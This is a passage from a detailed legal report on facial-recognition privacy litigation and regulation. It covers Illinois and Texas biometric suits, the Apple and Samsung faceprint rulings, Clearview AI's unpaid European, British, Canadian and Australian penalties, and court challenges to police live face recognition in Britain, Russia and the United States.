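Biometric Update suggested that the decisions could make it difficult for Illinois residents to sue companies with no operations in the state. Their effect may be narrower, because Robart distinguished the cases against Facebook, Google and Clearview, in which the plaintiffs said the company itself had reached into Illinois to collect photographs or scan faces. Clearview also allegedly had hundreds of customers in Illinois. But it did its scraping from New York, so *Vance* would help it if a court gave most weight to where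 the work took place.

### When only the state can sue

Texas has had its own biometric privacy law since 2009. Like BIPA, it requires companies to tell people and get their consent before capturing face data for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, but the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, five times BIPA's highest fixed sum.

The attorney general first used the law in 2022, in a suit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over photo tagging. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. That is more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois, but slightly less per resident, at about $45 compared with about $50. Unlike in Illinois, the money went to the state, and the people whose faces Facebook had scanned received nothing directly.

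Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in a settlement announced in May 2025. The settlement resolved a suit over face and voice data, along with disputes about location tracking and private browsing. The state announced only the total, which doesn't show how much Google paid for faceprints. If each of the three disputes had accounted for a third, the share for face and voice data would have been about $458 million. Google said the settlement did not require any new changes to its products.

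Unlike private plaintiffs, a state doesn't have to assemble a class, and it can seek penalties without proving that any particular person lost money. Vermont's second suit against Clearview failed because the company had no substantial business in the state, but Meta and Google could hardly have made that argument in Texas, where they had millions of users. Still, Texans had to wait 13 years for the first suit, and they could not have brought one themselves.

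### Who controls a faceprint on a phone?

Two decisions in 2026 concerned software that sorts the photos on a person's own device. Samsung's Gallery app makes a faceprint of each face it finds and groups pictures of the same person. Users said they could not turn this off, and that Samsung had not asked for their consent or published a policy on keeping the data.

The Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung on 7 August in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (FindLaw). Judge John Lee's opinion held that a company must have some control over face data before BIPA's rules on consent and retention apply. Samsung controlled the software, but the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that it controlled the data. Lee compared the app to a camera lucida, an optical device that helps an artist trace a sitter's features, because the device's maker does not possess the portraits.

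The comparison is a little generous to Samsung, because an artist decides whom to draw and the app scans every face automatically. Lee's better point was that the plaintiffs had not shown that the faceprints ever left the phone. Until September 2021, users could back up their photographs to Samsung's servers, but that did not mean the faceprints were copied too. He acknowledged that customers know much less than the manufacturer about how its software works, but they still had to make a plausible case before they could use discovery to find out more.

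The plaintiffs suing Apple over its Photos app reached discovery. They sued in 2020, and Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let the case proceed because they alleged that Apple had complete control of the faceprints on its customers' devices. In June 2026 she certified three classes of iPhone users (Bloomberg Law, *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit*, 2026). The Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal of that order (Young, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, 2026).

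Techlicious mentions an estimated 6.5 million Illinois users. At $5,000 each for reckless or intentional violations, the maximum is the $32.5 billion in the headline. If Apple had only been negligent, the maximum would be $6.5 billion, or $1,000 each. Judges can also award less.

Apple admits that it did not get written consent or publish a retention policy for the People album in its Photos app, but it argued that BIPA does not apply. It said that the album does not "know" who anyone is, and that Apple does not access or control the data (MLex, *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature*, 2025). At a hearing in August 2026, it added that the data are fully encrypted once they leave a user's device (Swift, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*, 2026).

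Rosenstengel rejected the encryption argument on 30 September. Apple copies the faceprints to its own servers to keep a customer's devices in sync. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she held that being able to lock, move or delete the data there is enough to control them, even if Apple cannot read them. Similarly, a left-luggage office has possession of a locked suitcase. Good security does not remove BIPA's duty to ask first, because keeping face data secure is a separate duty under the Act. This answers Apple's best reply, which is that BIPA is meant to prevent the misuse of faces and nobody can misuse data they cannot read.

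The judge did not find Apple liable, but left three questions for trial: whether the app scans the geometry of a face, whether the resulting faceprints could identify anyone, and who controls the faceprints that stay on a customer's device. Apple's position on identification is weaker than Facebook's was in *Zellmer*, because Apple's app keeps its faceprints and uses them to recognise the same person again. Its position on control is stronger, because the Seventh Circuit had criticised the judge's earlier approach to that question when it ruled for Samsung. She also removed the class whose claim rested only on cropped pictures of faces, because such pictures do not count as biometric data.

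If both rulings stand, a company can avoid much of the legal risk by keeping faceprints on the customer's device. That would protect people from a breach of the company's servers, but the software would still scan the faces of friends and strangers in the photographs without their consent.

### Passers-by on camera

The newest suits concern passers-by. In 2026 Virginia residents filed a proposed class action in a California federal court, alleging that Google's Nest cameras and doorbells scan and store the faces of people who walk past. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* reports that they object to the lack of consent. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reports that a second suit accuses Google of harvesting biometric data from millions of passers-by and alleges that the intrusion "goes beyond scanning faces". No ruling in either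 case was known as of December.

These plaintiffs have a sympathetic complaint but less legal protection than people in Illinois, where Google has long withheld the cameras' familiar-face recognition feature. Virginia has no equivalent of BIPA, so they will probably need to rely on general privacy law, perhaps California's, because Google is based there. Google can argue that the homeowner chooses to install the camera and turn on the feature, much as a Samsung customer takes the pictures. That argument would be weaker if Google keeps the faceprints on its own servers. A passer-by also can't change the camera's settings and may not know that it recognises faces.

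### How Clearview differs

Meta could afford to pay $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas. Apple makes more than $100 billion in profit a year, so even a $6.5 billion judgment would not threaten it. Clearview was worth an estimated $225 million when it offered the class suing it a stake in the company instead of cash. The law may favor the plaintiffs in all these cases, but a good claim against Clearview is worth much less than one against Meta or Apple.

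Facebook also knew who its users were and could notify them of the settlement through their accounts, which helps explain why about one in five filed claims. Clearview's administrator had to rely largely on advertisements. Dealing directly with users also makes it easier to comply with BIPA. Facebook, Google and Apple can each ask customers for consent on screen before making a faceprint, though this does not get consent from other people in the picture. Zellmer and the Nest plaintiffs are more like the people in Clearview's database, since they never chose to deal with the company that scanned them.

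Facebook also had less to lose than Clearview by changing its product. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its automatic tagging system and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. The Illinois settlement did not require all of this, and Facebook cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only one reason. People could still post photographs and tag their friends by hand, whereas Clearview's main business is searching a database of strangers' faces.

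## What have authorities outside the United States ordered Clearview to do?

Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in their countries and to delete the data it holds on them. Four European Union countries have also fined it a total of nearly €96 million. Clearview apparently has not paid any of this, and it is still fighting a British fine in court. The law these regulators applied is in some ways stricter than BIPA, but they have struggled to enforce it against an American company with no office or customers in their countries.

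### Why a public photograph is still protected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like Britain's version of it, covers any information about an identifiable person, including an ordinary photograph on a public web page. A company needs one of six legal grounds to copy such a photograph. The most familiar is consent, which Clearview has never asked for. The only other ground it could plausibly use is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to show that it has a proper reason for using the data, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech site Lupa, Vlačihová considers it extremely unlikely that Clearview could pass this test.

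The GDPR protects faceprints more strongly than photographs. A photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify someone. The company then needs one of ten exceptions, as well as an ordinary legal ground, to process it. BIPA makes a similar distinction between photographs and faceprints, but it leaves companies free to copy photographs.

The most promising exception for Clearview covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Someone who posts a selfie has published a picture, not measurements of their face, though the company could argue that publishing one publishes the other. Friends, employers or newspapers posted many of the other pictures of that person. European courts also read the exception narrowly. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man's public mention of his sexual orientation did not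 allow Facebook's owner to process other data about it.

France's regulator, the CNIL, reasoned in 2021 that people with pictures online do not reasonably expect a company to use those pictures to build a face recognition system for the police. After Italy fined Clearview, Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, replied that the company collected "only public data from the open internet", according to *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy*, an announcement by the Austrian privacy group noyb. A British tribunal later found that Clearview's scrapers did not bypass passwords, though some contractors' scrapers ignored websites' instructions not to scrape them. Ton-That's reply was therefore largely accurate, but it answers an accusation of hacking better than one of using people's data without a legal basis.

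### How the law reaches a company with no European office

The GDPR applies to a foreign company when it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or when its use of data is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour within the EU. Clearview had let some European police forces try its software, but it told the Italian regulator that its testing there had ended by March 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion*. European regulators have therefore relied mainly on the monitoring condition.

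Clearview told the Italian regulator that it did not monitor or profile anyone, because it saw itself as collecting pictures rather than following people. The regulator rejected this. A customer can read the photographs from a search as a partial record of someone's life. The British courts have examined this dispute far more closely than any regulator.

### Fines in four countries and a criminal complaint in Austria

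In May 2021 noyb and three other campaign groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data*. The complaints led to decisions in several countries. The Dutch regulator later opened its own investigation.

| Country | Date | Fine | Main orders | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, erase data on people in Italy, appoint an EU representative | No, as of April 2025 |
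| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, erase data on people in Greece, answer the complainant's request for her data | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop collecting without a legal ground, delete data on people in France within two months | No known payment |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or owe up to €5.1 million more | No known payment |

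Three of the fines are €20 million each because that is the most the GDPR allows for one set of linked breaches by a company with as little revenue as Clearview. Larger companies can be fined up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover.

France tried hardest to enforce its order. The CNIL gave Clearview formal notice in November 2021 and fined it when it did not comply. It then set a penalty of €100,000 for each day the company missed the new deadline, and in April 2023 it calculated that Clearview owed another €5.2 million. Penalties like these work when a company expects to pay eventually, but Clearview had ignored the original fine, so they added little pressure.

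In the Netherlands, Clearview did not file an objection, so it lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. A company that thinks a foreign fine can't be collected has good reason not to contest it, because taking part in the proceedings costs money and might help the regulator argue that the company accepted the country's authority.

Other regulators have ordered less. In 2021 Hamburg's regulator concluded that the GDPR applied to Clearview, but it ordered the company only to delete the faceprint of the man who had complained. In May 2023 Austria's regulator also found Clearview's conduct unlawful. It ordered the company to delete the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but did not fine it or order it to delete everyone else's data.

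In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the managers intended to enrich themselves unlawfully or to harm someone, which is much harder than proving a breach of the GDPR. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and no charges were known as of December 2026.

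### The British fine

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated Clearview jointly with its Australian counterpart. In May 2022 the ICO (2022) announced a fine of £7,552,800, less than half the roughly £17 million it had proposed six months earlier. It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting British residents' data and to delete what it had.

A few British organisations ran 721 Clearview searches on a trial basis between June 2019 and March 2020. By the time of the fine, Clearview's customers were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama. Clearview appealed, arguing that British law did not cover it.

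In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, ruled for Clearview, though it accepted much of the regulator's case. It reasoned that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb, so smoking, driving a car or attending a protest counts as behaviour, while height and hair colour do not. It therefore concluded that police are monitoring someone's behaviour when they use search results to work out what he has done or where to arrest him. The tribunal found Clearview's database so closely connected to this monitoring that the company's work was "related to" it.

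Clearview won because the tribunal accepted that all its customers were foreign police and security agencies or their contractors. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the British version carries over this exclusion. The tribunal decided that the regulator had no power over Clearview, just as it had none over Clearview's customers.

The regulator appealed, and three Upper Tribunal judges reversed the decision in October 2025. *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) held that the exclusion deals only with the division of powers between the EU and its member states. The judges compared the EU to a members' club, as lawyers on both sides had done. A club may leave some matters for its members to decide, but it has no reason to exempt people who never joined from its rules.

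The regulator still cannot act against foreign governments, because international law protects them. Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, argued that regulating the company would indirectly interfere with those governments. Her concern is reasonable, because if Clearview deleted every British face, police in Mexico would lose a tool they use to identify British suspects. But Clearview is a company, even if its customers are governments, and her argument could exempt any supplier whose product helps foreign police, however the supplier obtained it.

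The judges also doubted that all the customers were exempt. At the hearing in June 2025, Clearview said that only 20 percent of them were private contractors, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. The judges held that Clearview had to prove that those contractors were exercising state power, not just supplying services to a police force, and that it had not done so.

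### Can a company monitor people without looking at them?

The Upper Tribunal went further than the first tribunal by finding that Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. Proops had argued that monitoring means watching, analysing or learning something about a person. Clearview's software automatically gathers the pictures and sorts them by the shape of the face, not by what the person is doing, and no employee sees the results.

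The regulator's lawyers compared the database to a security camera running in a hotel lobby, which they said monitors guests even if nobody ever watches the recording. The judges agreed, reasoning that the hotel makes the recording so that somebody can look at it if needed. They thought Clearview's point about sorting by face counted against the company, because an investigator who wants to know what someone has been doing needs records arranged by person, which is how Clearview arranges them.

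For example, one man's pictures suggested that he was a father and had a partner, and placed him in Memphis at some point. They also showed him smoking, drinking, performing music and carrying a handgun, and included more than one police mugshot. Clearview's system had already gathered and sorted all this, and would have held it even if no customer had ever searched for him.

The comparison with a security camera is useful but inexact, because a camera records whatever happens in one place, whereas Clearview collects scattered pictures that other people took for their own reasons. If collecting and sorting pictures is enough to count as monitoring, an ordinary search engine or web archive might also be monitoring everyone who appears in it. The judges answered this concern by looking at the purpose of the collection. Clearview marketed its service as a way to identify people and learn about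 them, and had no other use for the data. An archive that saves whole pages and cannot search them by face would be easier to defend.

Clearview also argued that the law covers only the organisation that does the monitoring. The first tribunal had recognised that this would let a company avoid the GDPR by leaving the last step to somebody else. Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the question. She relied on the principle that courts should read a law narrowly when it applies in other countries. The Upper Tribunal replied that the GDPR expressly applies to some foreign companies, so there was no reason to strain its wording to limit its reach.

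The UK Upper Tribunal decided only that the regulator had the power to fine Clearview, although Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* described the fine as restored. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was proportionate. Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to challenge the regulator's power in the Court of Appeal, according to a December update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

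The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, it has three questions to decide:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in Britain?
2. If not, is its work "related to" monitoring by its customers?
3. If so, is that work exempt because the customers are foreign states?

Clearview wins only if the answer to the first question is no and it also wins on one of the other two. This account of the issues comes from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator, because Clearview's own argument was not among the published documents. Privacy International says Clearview does not claim a foreign state's immunity for its own activities.

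*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview may not be able to tell easily which faces are British. It estimated that in January 2022 only 2 percent of its images had data showing where they were taken. By that October it was adding about 75 million images a day, so it would soon have to repeat any deletion. The difficulty is real, but Clearview created it by collecting faces without knowing whose they were.

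No judgment was known as of December 2026. The appeal concerns the EU's GDPR as well as Britain's, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), an announcement by the barristers' chambers that represents both sides. The ruling will not bind courts in the EU, but they have few other detailed judgments on the subject to consult.

### Canada's three orders

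Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated Clearview together. In February 2021 they concluded that it had carried out mass surveillance of Canadians without their consent. Clearview had supplied its software to Canadian police, including the national force, but left the country in July 2020, during the investigation.

Canada's federal commissioner could only recommend that Clearview delete all Canadians' data, and Clearview refused. The three provinces have stronger powers, and in December 2021 each province ordered Clearview to stop collecting residents' pictures without consent and to delete those it had. Lewis Silkin's *Clearview AI not in the clear* (2022), a law firm's commentary, wrongly describes the result as an order to delete all Canadians' data.

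Clearview challenged the British Columbia order in court, arguing that the province had no authority over a company that had left, that the pictures were public, and that the order was impossible to obey. The province's Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2024. It found that Clearview had a sufficient connection with British Columbia because the company had collected data from people there and had once sold its services there. The province's law exempts publicly available information, but only from sources such as directories, newspapers and magazines, and the court accepted that social media pages are not among them. The argument that the order was impossible to obey was weak because Clearview had already tried to filter out pictures from Illinois, and a regulator can order a company to do what it reasonably can.

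Clearview did better in Alberta. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby agreed that the province's law applied to the company and that its exception for public information did not cover social media. But he held that this made the law restrict free expression more than Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows. Alberta required consent for almost any use of personal information found online, so the rule would also apply to ordinary search engines that index web pages. Feasby widened the exception to cover information that people had deliberately published on the internet.

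Clearview still had no right to carry on, because Alberta's law also requires a company to have a reasonable purpose for using personal information, and Feasby left in place the regulator's finding that Clearview had none. His reasoning poses less of a threat to a statute like BIPA, which does not restrict the indexing of photographs.

The provinces' orders did not end the dispute. In October 2025 Biometric Update reported that Clearview was also before an appeals court in Canada.

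### Australia's order and the decision not to pursue it

Australia's regulator found, in a decision published in November 2021, that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. It gave the company 90 days to destroy the images and faceprints of people in Australia. Clearview appealed. In May 2023 a tribunal agreed with the regulator that Australian law applied and that the company had needed consent, but rejected some of the regulator's other findings. Clearview dropped its appeal that August, which left the original order in force.

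In August 2024, Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that her office would take no further action against Clearview. She cited its limited resources, the investigations in other countries and the American class action. She also said that the company's practices were troubling and that the order still applied. It is unclear whether Clearview has ever complied.

Kind's decision is understandable, since a court case against an absent company could have used up much of a small regulator's budget. But the proceedings she cited could do little for Australians, because the American class included only people who had lived in the United States and the European orders cover people in Europe. If every regulator leaves enforcement to the others, Clearview can ignore all their orders.

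### Why the orders go unenforced

A regulator can usually collect a fine by seizing money or property in its own country, but Clearview has no known assets in any of the countries that fined it. Even delivering the decision can be difficult. The GDPR requires a foreign company to appoint a representative in the EU, which Clearview has not done, and Vlačihová reports that the Greek regulator tried to serve its decision and failed.

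In April 2025 Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, said he was working with the Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could then order the company to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. He complained that no international convention covered the problem.

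His hope looks optimistic, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect other governments' fines. New York's statute on foreign judgments, for example, excludes fines and other penalties but not compensation, which the GDPR lets individuals claim. Europeans who won damages from Clearview in a European court might therefore have more success collecting in New York than their regulators would. They would still have to show that the European court had authority over the company, and Clearview would probably raise the First Amendment again.

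Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the software. In 2024 the Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it was illegal. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned the sale or use in the EU of systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping. These measures keep Clearview out of the European market, but Europeans remain in its database, which American police can search.

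Holding directors personally liable might put more pressure on the company. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said it was investigating whether it could do this. It argued that directors are already liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, can stop it and choose not to. Clearview loses little by not doing business in Europe, but its directors may want to travel there. The Austrian complaint could eventually lead to a warrant that police across the EU would carry out. The threat is weaker for a director who stays in the United States, which would probably not extradite someone for conduct that is legal there. No regulator is known to have fined a Clearview director.

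The fines could also matter if Clearview's owners try to sell the company. The four EU countries' fines total nearly half of its estimated value in January 2024. A buyer that merged Clearview into a business with European offices would give regulators assets to seize, so the buyer might demand a lower price or insist on settling with regulators first.

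## Can people sue to stop police using face recognition at all?

People have sued to stop police from using face recognition. In Europe they have won clearer rules but no general ban. American courts have hardly begun to consider the question.

Someone suing over a single arrest, as Robert Williams did, has to show that police lacked good evidence for the arrest, and usually wants compensation. People can also challenge the practice itself by arguing that the law bars police from scanning faces, or allows it only under stricter rules, even if the software made no mistake.

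American law makes it difficult to sue to stop police using face recognition. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop sought a court order restricting chokeholds. The US Supreme Court let him claim damages but refused him the order, because he could not show that police would probably choke him again. Most people arrested after a false match would have the same problem. Detroit agreed to its new rules in a settlement, so no judge had to decide whether Williams could have demanded them.

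British courts are more willing to hear these cases. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because police had said they would use face recognition there. When she later sued London's Metropolitan Police, the force did not dispute her right to bring the case.

### Checking every face in the street

In most of the American arrest cases, police began by comparing a picture of one suspect with a database. In live face recognition, cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe London's system in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. If a passer-by's faceprint scores above a set threshold for similarity to someone on the list, officers receive an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop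 the person. Otherwise the system deletes the faceprint immediately.

The system checks a great many people, most of whom set off no alert. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments, or roughly 13,000 per deployment. The watchlists averaged about 15,500 names, and the cameras correctly identified an average of 0.06 percent of the people on them, or about nine per deployment.

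### Ed Bridges and the South Wales Police

Ed Bridges brought the first successful challenge to live face recognition, with support from the civil rights group Liberty. South Wales Police had used it near him in Cardiff twice, while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest against the arms trade in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and nobody stopped him.

Two High Court judges ruled for the police in 2019. They accepted that making a faceprint interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even if the software deletes it almost at once. But they thought that data protection law, a national code on cameras and the force's own policies regulated the practice well enough and that the interference was proportionate.

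In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of Bridges's five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of*, identifies the same three faults:

1. **Too much discretion.** Article 8 allows an interference only if it is "in accordance with the law", so the rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The force's policies had no criteria for where cameras could go. They also let officers put people on a watchlist simply because they wanted intelligence about them.
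2. **A deficient impact assessment.** Data protection law required the force to assess the risks to people's rights. Its assessment wrongly assumed that its use of the technology complied with Article 8.
3. **No adequate check for bias.** British public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more errors for some races or for one sex.

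Bridges had to prove only that the police had failed to check properly whether the software was biased, not that it was. The US Constitution has no close equivalent, because a claim under the Equal Protection Clause requires proof of a discriminatory purpose.

The Court of Appeal still thought the interference was proportionate. The judges considered the effect on Bridges negligible and held that it did not count for more because the cameras had affected many other people in the same way. That is a reasonable way to assess one man's injury, but it leaves out a major objection from campaigners, that nobody can walk through a city without an identity check. The court declared the past use unlawful but did not forbid the technology. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and later resumed using face recognition.

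### Shaun Thompson and the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024 cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist and on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Police officers doubted they had the right person but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, although he showed several identity documents.

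Thompson and Carlo sued in May 2024. The police paid Thompson a settlement over the stop and replaced their policy that September. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the changes, which included removing "associates" of wanted people from the categories officers could put on a watchlist. The suit may well have influenced the new policy, but the police had decided to review the old one two months before the claimants sued.

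The claimants then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still let officers choose almost any busy place. The policy allows cameras in crime hotspots, at certain security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. To find hotspots, the police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police area. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 percent of London. The police said that hotspots covered 25 percent, and that the parts where they could physically place cameras covered 7.6 percent.

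In April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports, reasoning that the share of a city a policy covers doesn't determine whether it is lawful or arbitrary. They found that the rules on where cameras can go work together with the rules on who can be on the list and why. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, taking into account whether it might deter people from protesting. These rules are much clearer than the ones in *Bridges*, but the proportionality check depends on the police assessing their own plans.

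Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, and Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the ruling leaves room for other challenges. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had neglected their equality duty, and the judges called the submissions on discrimination "thin". The judges also declined to speculate about permanent camera networks. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that the police announced in June that they would install dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year. In November Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 officers were trying out handheld face recognition, which the judgment did not cover either.

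Big Brother Watch supported Thompson's attempt to appeal and was still raising money for it on 30 April, according to *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). No appeal ruling was known as of December 2026.

### How often are the alerts wrong?

The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The same deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). After the judgment, the police commissioner gave a figure of 12 false alerts for the previous year in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

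These are good results, but they depend on how many wanted people walk past. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Their rate of false alerts per face was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's.

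Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. Suppose the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone. If half the crowd was Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 percent of the time. If the crowd matched London's population, which is about 13.5 percent Black, the chance would be about four in a million.

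The software might not be the only cause of the disparity. False matches usually occur between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black faces would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. This would be unfair to them whatever the cause.

### A protester on the Moscow underground

Police can also violate someone's rights by identifying them correctly. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Police found pictures of this solo protest on Telegram, a messaging service. Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* recounts his claim that they identified him with face recognition, then used live cameras to find and arrest him several days later. A court fined him for protesting without first notifying the authorities.

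Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly and the Russian government did not deny it. This generous approach to evidence matters because police can otherwise defeat a challenge by keeping their methods secret.

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It held that using technology as intrusive as face recognition against a peaceful protester did not meet a "pressing social need", and that live face recognition required even stronger safeguards. The result differs from *Bridges* partly because Glukhin was arrested and fined, while the software had no consequences for Bridges.

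The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not ban police face recognition. Cocito (2024) reads it as requiring detailed rules and safeguards before police use the technology to identify protesters. The judgment was unlikely to change anything in Russia, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights and stopped carrying out the court's judgments. It is more useful to protesters in Britain, where courts must take it into account.

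### Is a face search a search under the Fourth Amendment?

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether running someone's face through a database is a search under the Fourth Amendment. If it is not a search, the amendment does not require police to have a warrant or even suspicion. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and what people knowingly show the public generally gets no protection.

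That rule seems to apply easily to faces. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". Appeals courts have also let police check number plates against databases without any suspicion. On this view, face recognition software only does what an officer with a good memory could do, but faster.

The best reply comes from *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a man when they obtained 127 days of his phone's location records. The records were cheap to get and let police trace his past movements. A network of face recognition cameras could produce a similar record, and people could not avoid it by leaving their phones at home. But the court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

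*Carpenter* is therefore most useful against police who use face recognition to reconstruct someone's movements, and much less useful against a detective trying to identify one shoplifter. A Clearview search is harder to classify because a single picture can bring up photographs from many years of someone's life. Live scanning is also hard to classify because it checks everyone but may keep no record of people who don't match.

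The closest American precedent is about aerial surveillance. Baltimore's police photographed most of the city from planes and kept the images for 45 days, which let them trace people's movements even though each person was only a dot. Community activists challenged the whole programme in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), and the Fourth Circuit appeals court held, by eight votes to seven, that using the images to trace people was a search. Face recognition would have made the tracing easier, because police had to identify the people in the images by other means.

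If courts treat a face search as a search under the Constitution, a detective with a picture of one suspect could ask a judge for a warrant. But police could not get a warrant for each person who might walk past a camera, so live scanning would need an exception to the warrant requirement.

### Immigration agents with phones

The American cases most likely to test these questions concern Mobile Fortify, an app that lets federal immigration agents identify people by pointing a phone at them. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A complaint described in Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* alleges that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025. EPIC (2025), citing an official privacy document,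 reports that people cannot opt out and that the government keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are US citizens.

Illinois has sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arguing that the department is in effect running a national biometric registry without warrants or consent, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. In Maine, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan brought a class action after watching immigration arrests in public. They say agents scanned their faces, recorded their number plates and warned them that they were being added to a database (Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters*). Another complaint, filed in a California federal court in July 2026, concerns surveillance of protesters and legal observers. The plaintiffs object that DHS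 rescinded a 2023 directive restricting face recognition.

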